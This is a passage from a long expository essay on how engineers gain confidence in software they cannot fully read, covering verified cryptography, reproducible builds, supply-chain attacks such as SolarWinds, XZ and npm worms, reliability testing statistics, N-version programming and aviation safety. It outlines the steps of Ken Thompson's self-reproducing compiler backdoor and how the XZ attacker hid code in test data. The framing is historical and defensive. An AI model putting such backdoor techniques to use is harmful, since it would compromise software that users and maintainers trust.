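The second product needs the step twice. A program that did the step only once would pass many tests and fail the rest. With primes used in practice, of 255 bits or more, the inputs that need an extra step can be so rare that random tests never include one.

Fiat Cryptography, developed at MIT, generates this kind of arithmetic. Its creators wrote the general methods once in the proof assistant Rocq and proved them correct. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic With Proofs, Without Compromises* (Erbsen et al., 2020) explains how the tool specializes these methods into fast C for a given prime and type of processor. Programmers previously had to write such code by hand for each prime.

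HACL* covers whole encryption and hashing algorithms. It came out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with partners including the French institute INRIA. The programmer writes two versions in a language called F*: a simple specification that follows the published standard, and a fast implementation. F* checks a proof that both compute the same results, that the implementation never accesses memory it shouldn't, and that its sequence of operations doesn't depend on secret data. A compiler called KreMLin, later renamed KaRaMeL, then removes the proofs and translates the implementation into C.

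According to Beurdouche and Zinzindohoue's *HACL⋆ cryptographie formellement vérifiée dans Firefox* (2018), HACL* contains the algorithms needed for the most common cryptographic operations, and Firefox began using it in 2017. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) reports that the Linux kernel also uses HACL*, and that Google had put Fiat Cryptography's code into BoringSSL, the library that Chrome uses.

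### Why maintainers read the generated C anyway

*Introducing KreMLin* (2016) set the goal of generating C tidy enough to satisfy a veteran Windows programmer. But Protzenko, who wrote much of KreMLin, recalls in a 2019 blog post, *Generating C code that people actually want to use*, that Mozilla's engineers read the output more closely than his team had expected.

The reviewers objected to variables with names like `uu__123456`, function arguments that did nothing, unused helper functions, and single algorithms spread over 20 files. KreMLin also printed only the parentheses that C requires, and nobody could remember whether `+` or `<<` comes first. None of this affected what the program did, but the researchers changed the generator so that its code looked like a C programmer's work. Protzenko decided that the demands had been fair.

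Editing the generated files by hand would have been quicker, but the proof would no longer have applied to them. Mozilla therefore set up an automatic check that regenerates the C code and reports an error if anybody has changed it. The Linux developers, however, "tweaked" the generated code to suit the kernel, according to comments in the kernel's files.

Python adopted HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code, after a security flaw was found in its code for SHA-3, a standard hashing method. *Replace built-in hashlib with verified implementations from HACL** (msprotz, 2022) proposed the switch in November 2022. Protzenko announced the result in April 2025, and readers discussing *15,000 lines of verified cryptography now in Python* worked out that it would arrive with version 3.14 that October. The rule for maintainers of CPython, the main version of Python, is "Never manually edit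 HACL* files." They record which version of HACL* they imported and must put any adjustments in the import script.

### What the proofs left out

Protzenko's team found one bug in a compiler and two in the handwritten C code that accompanied the verified code. In one of the C bugs, a borrowed file of definitions for Windows made the program write two bytes into a space meant for one. An early version of the generated code also ran out of memory for nested function calls because it relied on an optimization that some of Mozilla's compilers didn't perform.

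In October 2025 Python's maintainers had to import a new version of HACL* to fix a memory leak, in which the program kept memory it no longer needed. Proofs of memory safety normally show that a program never reads or writes in the wrong place, but not that it releases memory after use. HACL*'s C code also has to pass through an ordinary compiler, which can undo protection against timing attacks, as Clang did when compiling Kyber.

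Something similar happened at Intel on a larger scale. For years its proofs had covered whether the execution engine produced the right results. In 2018, the Spectre and Meltdown attacks showed that a processor can produce the right results and still reveal secret data through side effects such as timing. Intel then adapted its verification tools to look for leaks. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) describes the method and reports that it uncovered previously unknown potential leaks in the part of the chip that Intel had already been verifying.

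Proof has worked very well against the errors it covers, far better than Cloudflare's tests or the Pentium's. People still have to read the specification and any code outside the proof. The specification is much shorter than the implementation and its proof, but not necessarily easy to read. Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, said in its 2023 slides that a verified version probably exists for any modern algorithm, but conceded that the specifications are in unfamiliar formal languages. Most of the maintainers who accept this code find the specification, which the proof doesn't check, harder to read than the verified C.

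## How can anyone tell that a shipped program matches its reviewed source?

Mozilla automatically checks whether anyone has altered the C code generated for HACL*. Most software ships without such a check. People review source in a public repository, but users download something else, such as a compressed script, a package or a binary. If an attacker adds code between the repository and the download, people reviewing the source won't see it.

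### What a minifier removes

JavaScript, the language of web pages, shows the problem on a small scale. A programmer might write this function:

```
function totalPrice(items, taxRate) {
    let total = 0;
    for (const item of items) {
        total += item.price * item.quantity;
    }
    // Tax applies to the whole order.
    return total * (1 + taxRate);
}
```

A minifier might turn it into this:

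```
function totalPrice(t,e){let n=0;for(const e of t)n+=e.price*e.quantity;return n*(1+e)}
```

Both versions do the same thing. The minifier kept the name `totalPrice` because other scripts may call the function, and `price` and `quantity` because the data uses those names. It shortened the other names, and `e` now means an item inside the loop and the tax rate outside it. Another tool can put the line breaks back and guess at the names, but it cannot recover the comment.

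To debug a minified script, programmers use a source map, a file that links positions in the script to positions in the source. For this function, one entry would link the 30th character of the script, `n`, to the ninth character of the source's second line, where the programmer wrote `total`. The browser can then display the original code, but it does not check that this code produces the script, so a source map gives no protection against a dishonest developer.

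Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019), in *Anything to Hide?*, collected 967,149 scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites and trained a neural network to recognize transformed code. They found that 38 percent of the scripts contained transformed code, most of it minified. Fewer than 1 percent of all scripts used advanced obfuscation, which deliberately makes code hard to understand, for example by encoding parts of it. They also tested popular minifiers and obfuscators, and only about half of the transformed code behaved exactly like the original. Website owners apparently accepted these tools anyway, perhaps because they test the minified version and soon hear about a broken page.

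### What stores and licenses ask for

A browser extension can often see everything its user does on the web, so store operators have more reason to check its code. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* allow minified and machine-generated code in Firefox extensions, but developers must also submit the source and instructions for reproducing the build. Mozilla's *Source code submission* advises developers not to minify, because minifying rarely protects their code.

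According to Mozilla's *Help our source code review process*, its system now automatically tries to build some extensions from the submitted source and compares the result with the upload. When the two match, the review can go much faster. Review can still be slow. In the replies, one developer trying to get an extension reinstated complained that a previous review had taken three and a half months.

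Google's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018) announced a different rule for the Chrome store, which then held more than 180,000 extensions. Google banned obfuscated code but still allowed minified code, which it considered much easier to review. According to VentureBeat's *Google updates Chrome Web Store review process*, over 70 percent of the malicious and policy-violating extensions that Google blocked contained obfuscated code. Many harmless extensions may have contained it too, so we can't judge from that figure how good a warning sign obfuscation was. Under Google's rule, reviewers can examine the script that users will run, but without its original names and comments.

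Free-software licenses give users the right to change a program, so the GNU General Public License (GPL) defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Anyone who distributes a GPL program must make that form available, and a minified script doesn't qualify if the programmer works on a readable version. Debian applies the same test to the software in its operating system, and its own machines build the packages from source. People disagree about the preferred form of a trained AI model, because developers can modify a model by training it further but cannot recreate it without the original data.

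### Harmful code outside the repository

Npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, let developers upload whatever files they liked. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a package with around two million downloads a week, had stopped using it and handed it over to a volunteer. The volunteer made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream. In October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared on npm with harmful code in its minified file, aimed at users of the Bitcoin wallet Copay. The public repository did not contain this code, so anyone who reviewed the source there saw nothing wrong.

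The code went unnoticed for about six weeks. Then some developers traced a warning about an outdated encryption function to flatmap-stream, read the minified file and discovered the attack. They knew where to look only because of the warning. If anyone had rebuilt the minified file from the public source, they would have seen the difference on the first day.

### A backdoor that is in no source

Rebuilding a program from its source helps verify the shipped copy only if the build tools have not been tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the danger in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile the next version, and his argument depends on this.

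He first showed that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source. C programmers write `\v` for a character called the vertical tab, whose code number is 11. Suppose a compiler does not support `\v` yet. Its programmer adds these lines to its source:

```
if (c == 'v')
    return 11;
```

The programmer compiles this and gets a compiler that translates `\v` into 11. Now the source can use `\v` itself:

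```
if (c == 'v')
    return '\v';
```

The number 11 has disappeared from the source, but the compiler still produces it, because the previous binary inserts it during each compilation.

A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret way in.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
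3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and restores the original source.

From then on, the source of both the compiler and the login program is clean. Anyone who recompiles the compiler from its clean source still gets a doctored compiler, because the old binary puts the changes back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code could protect people from a program like this. He added that he could have hidden the backdoor in other tools or even in the processor's microcode.

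Thompson seems to have really planted a backdoor in a compiler, but accounts differ on whether anyone noticed. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) describes a victim who never found it, even by disassembling the binaries, because the doctored compiler had also tampered with the disassembler. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, reports that someone in another department noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. This version seems more likely because it gives a specific cause for the growth, a text constant that the backdoor handled wrongly. If it is right, the compiler's file size exposed a backdoor that reading the source could not have revealed.

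### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes how to detect such a backdoor using another compiler. Suppose an engineer has a suspect compiler's source and a binary that the compiler is said to have produced from that source.

The engineer first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the other compiler. The new binary contains different instructions from the suspect binary, because the two compilers translate C differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. The engineer then uses the new binary to compile the same source again. Without a backdoor, the suspect compiler would produce the same output from its own source, so the final binary should match the suspect binary bit for bit. If the suspect contains Thompson's backdoor, the two will differ, because the other compiler had no instructions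 to insert it.

The method works only if the other compiler translates this particular source correctly and doesn't contain the same backdoor, although it can be slow and have bugs elsewhere. The suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. The engineer also needs the suspect's complete source and a computer that doesn't falsify the comparison. If these conditions hold, a match shows that the binary corresponds to what Wheeler calls its "putative source code". Somebody still has to read that source, because a match doesn't show that it is harmless.

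Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. In the mailing-list exchange *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) pointed out that the same doubt applies to every layer of a computer, so people eventually have to take something on faith. Wheeler answered that engineers can treat other components as part of the "compiler" and test them too, which extends the method but doesn't remove the need to trust something. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another free operating system, built its software from a starting program of only 357 bytes, which a patient person can check by hand. They still had to trust the processor and the running operating system.

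### Building the same program twice

Most programs don't compile themselves, so a simpler check is enough, in which somebody else builds the same source and compares the result with the shipped program. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can recreate the artifact bit for bit.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps as by far the most common. Many tools write the current time into the file, so compiling the same source a minute later gives a different binary. Others record the name of the folder they ran in. Checking by hand whether each difference is harmless would bring back the reading that the comparison was meant to replace, and a person could miss a backdoor hidden among the timestamps. Developers therefore change the tools to use a fixed date and a neutral folder name,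 so that a computer can compare the files without human judgment.

Comparing two builds takes much less work than Nuclear Electric's check for Sizewell B, where engineers had to match instructions to source statements. It also provides less assurance, because a compiler bug or a backdoor in the source will appear in both builds.

Debian developers have worked on reproducible builds for more than 12 years and fixed 4,347 bugs that interfered with them. In May 2026 Levsen reported that independent rebuilds of Debian's next release matched 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary PC processors, and 98.3 percent of those that run on any processor. On two less common processors the share was about 91 percent. The Reproducible Builds project also runs a harder test that varies the build conditions, and 95.4 percent of the next release passed it.

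That month Debian began requiring packages to be reproducible, which it had previously only recommended. *Bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software would block new packages from the next release if nobody could reproduce them, as well as existing packages that had been reproducible but no longer were. Levsen adds that the release team can grant exceptions and won't yet remove old packages that fail. He also wants more people to run rebuilding machines, because users who rely only on his have to trust him.

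### Why package registries lag behind

Debian builds its packages on its own machines and records how each was built. Developers who publish on npm or PyPI, the Python registry, usually build their packages wherever they like and upload the result. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reproducible packages from verifiable ones. A package is verifiable only if an outsider can also work out which source version, tools and commands produced it.

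They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries without human help. These are the results for packages that carried no signed record of their origin:

| Registry | Rebuild finished | Matched, of those finished | Matched, of all tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

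A match here allows differences in documentation and package information but not in code. The figures also leave out packages that do not link to any public source, which made up 15 to 42 percent of packages, depending on the registry. But a better rebuilding tool would find more matches. Rust does best partly because its packages record the source version they came from. When Solarin and colleagues investigated failures among packages with origin records, they most often found that the version of a build tool or another package had changed since the original build.

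Tests that require identical files give much lower numbers. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) used two automated tools to rebuild popular Python packages without compiled components. The rebuilt file was identical to the published one for 15.4 percent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 percent of the other's. After the researchers discounted differences they could explain as harmless, 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds from the right source matched. For Java's main registry, *AROMA+* (2026) reports that automatic rebuilding is feasible for 32 percent of packages and that 12 percent of those, or about 4 percent of the total, are fully reproducible. A difference that an outsider finds in one of these registries will usually be harmless, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

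Registries have therefore turned to signed records of origin, often called provenance. When a service such as GitHub builds a package, it can sign a statement naming the repository, the version of the source and the build instructions. A user can check the signature without rebuilding anything. Only 2.0 to 6.6 percent of packages in the four registries carry such a record, according to Solarin and colleagues. Packages with records matched their source more often, mostly because their developers already had better build habits. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the records, the success rate fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

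A signed record shows which service built a package and from what source. Users still have to trust the service, the build instructions and everyone who can change the repository.

### SolarWinds: the build differed from the repository

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, broke into the company's build system. Whenever the system compiled Orion, the intruders' software replaced one source file with a doctored copy, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates with its own key, and up to 18,000 customers installed them in 2020.

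The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion was never in the source repository, so no reviewer could have found it there. The company's signature gave false reassurance. A signed record of origin might have done the same, since the compromised build system would have recorded the correct source version. Rebuilding Orion on separate machines would have revealed the difference between the shipped program and its source, but only SolarWinds could have done this because the source was private.

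FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the attack in December 2020. Through monitoring, its staff noticed that somebody had registered a new phone to an employee's account. They traced the intrusion to Orion, converted its binary back into approximate source code and read that until they found the backdoor. The first customers had installed the updates months earlier. After the discovery, SolarWinds began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

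### XZ: the release archive differed from the repository

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for about two years and became a maintainer. In February and March 2024 this person published two releases whose archives contained a build script that was not in the repository. During a build, the script extracted hidden code from what looked like test data and added it to a library. On some systems the program that handles remote logins loads that library.

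Reproducible builds would not have exposed the backdoor. Debian built its package from the release archive, and anyone who rebuilt it from the same archive would have got the same backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script. But release archives of this kind normally include generated files that the repository lacks, so a reviewer would have expected some differences and might have ignored this one.

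Reading the repository did not help much either. The test data was public, but a person can't tell by looking whether a deliberately damaged compressed file contains something else. Jia Tan had also added a stray period to a readable configuration file, which disabled a security feature in some builds, and nobody noticed until after the attack came to light.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ, examined the build script and the machine code, and published his findings on March 29. The doctored releases had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions of the main ones. Observing the program's behavior exposed the tampering, but this was lucky, because few people would have investigated a half-second delay.

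### Attacks on package registries

Attacks on npm have mostly targeted the accounts of trusted developers. In September 2025 attackers used a fake email to trick one maintainer into giving up his login details, then published doctored versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Later that month a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of packages by using stolen credentials to publish infected versions.

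Similar attacks continued in 2026. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a July release that stole developers' passwords and keys as soon as they installed it, despite npm's recent security improvements. In August, a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages with two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count and reports that the attackers had taken over GitHub accounts linked to popular packages.

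Solarin and colleagues note that in several recent attacks on npm and PyPI, the published package differed from the reviewed source. An independent rebuild could have caught these attacks, at least for packages whose rebuilds normally match. The check works better for hijacked legitimate packages, which usually have a clean source to compare with, than for packages that were malicious from the start, which may match their source perfectly. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that hijacked packages made up only 7 percent of about 5,400 malicious packages published between December 2025 and October 2026, but accounted for more than 99 percent of the recorded download exposure.

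Signed records of origin can expose an attacker who steals a password and uploads a package from another computer, because the package will have no record. But so few packages have records that a missing one rarely looks suspicious. A malicious package can also have a valid record. In *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, Mascellino (2026) reports such a case from September 2026. If attackers control the account that holds the repository, they can change the source too. Even a rebuild will then match, so somebody has to notice the change in the source itself.

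Security companies have found many of these attacks by scanning new releases automatically and having analysts read the suspicious ones. TechRadar credits ChainDrop's discovery to researchers at one such company, Aikido. The analysts read the published package instead of the repository, so keeping harmful code out of the repository doesn't hide it from them. Some developers now wait several days before installing a new release so that scanners can check it first. A delay of a few days would not have protected event-stream's users, because its harmful code stayed on npm for about six weeks.

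## How much testing would make up for not reading?

An engineer who can't read an artifact can still run it many times and count the failures. This requires no knowledge of what is inside, so it works equally well for a compiled program, a circuit or a controller fitted to data. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed, but for the most critical systems it is far too many to be practical.

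### The basic calculation

Suppose a reactor's protection system fails on a fraction p of the occasions when the reactor needs it, which engineers call demands. It handles a single demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n separate demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p, an engineer runs enough tests that a system this bad would almost certainly have failed at least once. If C is the confidence the engineer wants, then (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 1 − C. When p is small, this works out to:

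```
n ≈ ln(1/(1 − C)) / p
```

For 99 percent confidence the top of the fraction is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. For 95 percent it is about 3.

| Claim | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

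Here 99 percent confidence means that a system failing once in 1,000 demands would pass 4,600 tests in a row only one time in a hundred. If the 55,000 random tests at Sizewell B had all passed and resembled real demands, they could have supported a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, though the operator claimed only one in 1,000.

The last row shows the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, and 4.6 billion hours is about 525,000 years. The target is not absurdly strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

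Driverless cars have the same problem on a smaller scale. Road crashes kill about 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A few million miles are enough for injuries and minor crashes, which are much more common. For deaths, most of the evidence has to come from crash data collected after the cars are in service.

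### Why other evidence doesn't close the gap

Engineers normally repair a program as they test it, so they might need less testing if they measured how fast it improves and projected the trend forward. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate had fallen from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain longest hardly ever cause a failure.

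A system that seldom acts is easier to test. If a computer receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to reach the same target in about 16 months. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and engineers can't test it much faster than it runs in flight.

The same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what else could justify confidence in a program. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person revises an initial belief as evidence comes in. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, that person would first have to watch it do so for a billion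 hours.

Someone who starts with a favorable opinion needs less testing, but the opinion has to be nearly as strong as the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure has to believe in roughly those odds before the test begins.

A good record with earlier products can't justify such a strong belief. If a company's method has succeeded on all of its last ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success on the next is about 11 in 12. Even that figure is generous, because the company can rarely show that the earlier products met a target of one in a billion. Mathematical proof can add more, but its specification may be wrong, as Intel found. Combining this evidence gives more confidence than any one kind, though Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the improvement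 dramatic.

They concluded that nobody could show in advance that complex software met the airliner target. The avionics standard DO-178 deals with this by specifying how to develop and check software, without requiring a failure rate. Its current version still offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate of defects found, because those methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators set a very strict requirement and then accepted evidence that couldn't show the software met it.

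In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. They were also unhappy that some readers had cited the earlier paper to defend DO-178, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini thought people should instead admit how little confidence they had and decide openly whether to accept the risk.

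### Can several programs check one another?

A majority vote among identical programs, like those in Sizewell B's four guardlines, can't correct a bug they all share. In the 1970s researchers therefore proposed having separate teams write different programs from one specification. If the programs failed independently, engineers could test each one as far as was feasible and multiply the failure rates. With three programs that each failed once in a million runs, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

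In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on the same million random cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that six programs never failed and that the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 cases of shared failure, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

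Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two given programs both fail on one in a hundred of the hard inputs, so they fail together once in 10,000 inputs. That is 100 times as often as the once in a million you would get by multiplying their failure rates.

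Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the students' way of working casual, thought 200 acceptance tests too few, and said that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. A NASA study of 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The critics had no measurements showing that better methods make failures independent, though they were right that student programs of under about 1,000 lines are a poor stand-in for flight software.

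When Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, they failed on about one case in 25,000, compared with one in 1,400 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle through three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

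On average, voting among three of the AI programs cut the failures from 387 per million to 131. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Changing the model or the language did little to prevent shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models do so more often.

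Even a perfect experiment could not establish that programs fail independently to the degree airliners need. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, but engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

### When failure-free tests mislead

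The calculation is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the tests leave out the situations that cause trouble, a million successes are no evidence about those situations. The long clean record of Cloudflare's old parser, for example, no longer applied once the company changed the software around it.

The artifact also has to stay the same during testing. If a test reveals a bug and a programmer fixes it, the count of test hours goes back to zero, since the fix may have introduced a worse one. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a program around the clock and updates it every month. Each version collects at most 720,000 hours, which, with no failures, supports a claim of about one failure in 156,000 hours. Earlier versions provide some evidence about the new one, but only to the extent that someone can show the update didn't matter.

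Finally, the artifact must behave the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Repeating the test would only have produced more good results. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess pollution by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

### How did airliners become so safe?

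In 1929 commercial airplanes had about one fatal accident for every million miles flown. John Downer, who studies risk and regulation, points out in a book review for the LSE that at that rate there would now be over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Airliners have become extremely reliable, although no test could have shown in advance that they would be.

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that airliners are trustworthy because the industry learns from experience in service, not because of the official calculations. Manufacturers change their designs in small steps, so most of a new aircraft's design has already flown for years on older models. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, so weaknesses show up quickly. Investigators then publish what went wrong, and the whole industry fixes it. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer adds that other industries can't easily copy this. Nuclear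 reactors, for example, had a combined operating time of only about 17,000 years by 2019, and their designs vary a good deal.

The repairs can work well, as a recent case shows. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude, and Airbus concluded that solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix. *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* (Learmount, 2025) reports that by December 1, only days after regulators had ordered the fix, Airbus said about 100 aircraft were still waiting for it.

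Service history still falls short of the official target. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If one system never failed in that time, the record would support a claimed failure rate of about one in 22 million hours. The rest of the confidence has to come from older aircraft, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

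Many engineers would give more of the credit to standards such as DO-178 and the discipline they impose. Their best example is the A320, which entered service in 1988 with computers doing most of the work that mechanical controls had done. *Design for Validation* quotes a British regulator admitting that nobody could fully verify the software. Yet there is no well-known airliner crash in which critical flight software failed to meet its requirements, and service history can't explain why newly written software worked well.

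### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 began carrying passengers in 1968, and Boeing introduced the MAX version in 2017. The MAX's larger engines sat farther forward and tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose back down, so that the MAX would handle like older 737s and pilots would need little new training. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. By then, the whole MAX fleet had flown at most a few million hours.

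On paper, the MAX was the kind of aircraft Downer's account favors, a modest update of a design with 50 years of service. But that record did not cover MCAS, which existed partly because Boeing wanted to present the update as small. This supports Downer's point that experience is what counts, but it also shows how easily a manufacturer can claim experience it doesn't have. Investigation was also too slow. After the first crash, the US regulator, the FAA, estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

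The MAX crashes are harder to reconcile with the view that standards deserve most of the credit. MCAS did what its requirements said, so checking the code against them would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation and correct it within seconds. It therefore underrated the danger in normal flight, which helped determine how much protection the design needed. Defenders of the process can fairly reply that a proper safety assessment would have caught this, but the assessment depended on a guess about pilots that was corrected only after fatal crashes.

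Standards seem to be good at making software match its requirements, while experience in service reveals when the requirements are wrong. Neither ensures that every aircraft is built correctly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because bolts were missing, an error that Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls simple and preventable. Service history can be evidence that a design is safe, but only if the factory keeps building it correctly.

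## How did lenders and bank regulators come to accept statistical models?

A lender that makes 100,000 loans finds out within a few years roughly how many borrowers fail to repay, whereas an aircraft maker may never learn whether its estimate of a very rare failure was right. Lenders could therefore judge a model by a backtest, which compares its past predictions with what happened. Bank regulators later relied on backtests for models of trading losses, with much worse results.

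### From loan officers to scorecards

For most of the twentieth century a loan officer decided who got credit, usually after an interview. In 1941 the economist David Durand used statistics to look for differences between good and bad installment loans. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to sell this kind of analysis to lenders, and the company built its first scorecard in 1958. A scorecard is a table that gives points for facts about an applicant, such as years in the same job. The lender adds up the points and accepts applicants above a cutoff. A home telephone might be worth 12 points only because past borrowers with telephones had repaid more often.

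Credit cards brought in more applications than loan officers could handle. Lyn Thomas reported in a 2000 survey of the field that defaults fell by half or more at card issuers that switched to scoring in the late 1960s. The few opponents included Noel Capon, a marketing professor, who objected in 1982 to the "brute force empiricism" of judging people by anything that happened to predict repayment. Backtests of scorecards also leave out refused applicants, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Some lenders therefore accept a few applicants who score below the cutoff and see whether they repay.

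Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Age caused difficulty because it helped predict repayment. Regulation B, which implements the act, lets a lender give points for age only if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender must build the system from data on good and bad applicants, validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. Even then, the lender can't count old age against anyone aged 62 or over.

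Thomas credits the two acts with securing the acceptance of scoring, though their formal effect was narrower. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* points out that the definition matters only for systems that consider age, and the scores that credit bureaus sell do not. But the law probably helped scoring in practice, because a lender with a scorecard could show that it had applied the same rule to everyone, while a loan officer's judgment left no such evidence.

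### How a lender finds its reasons

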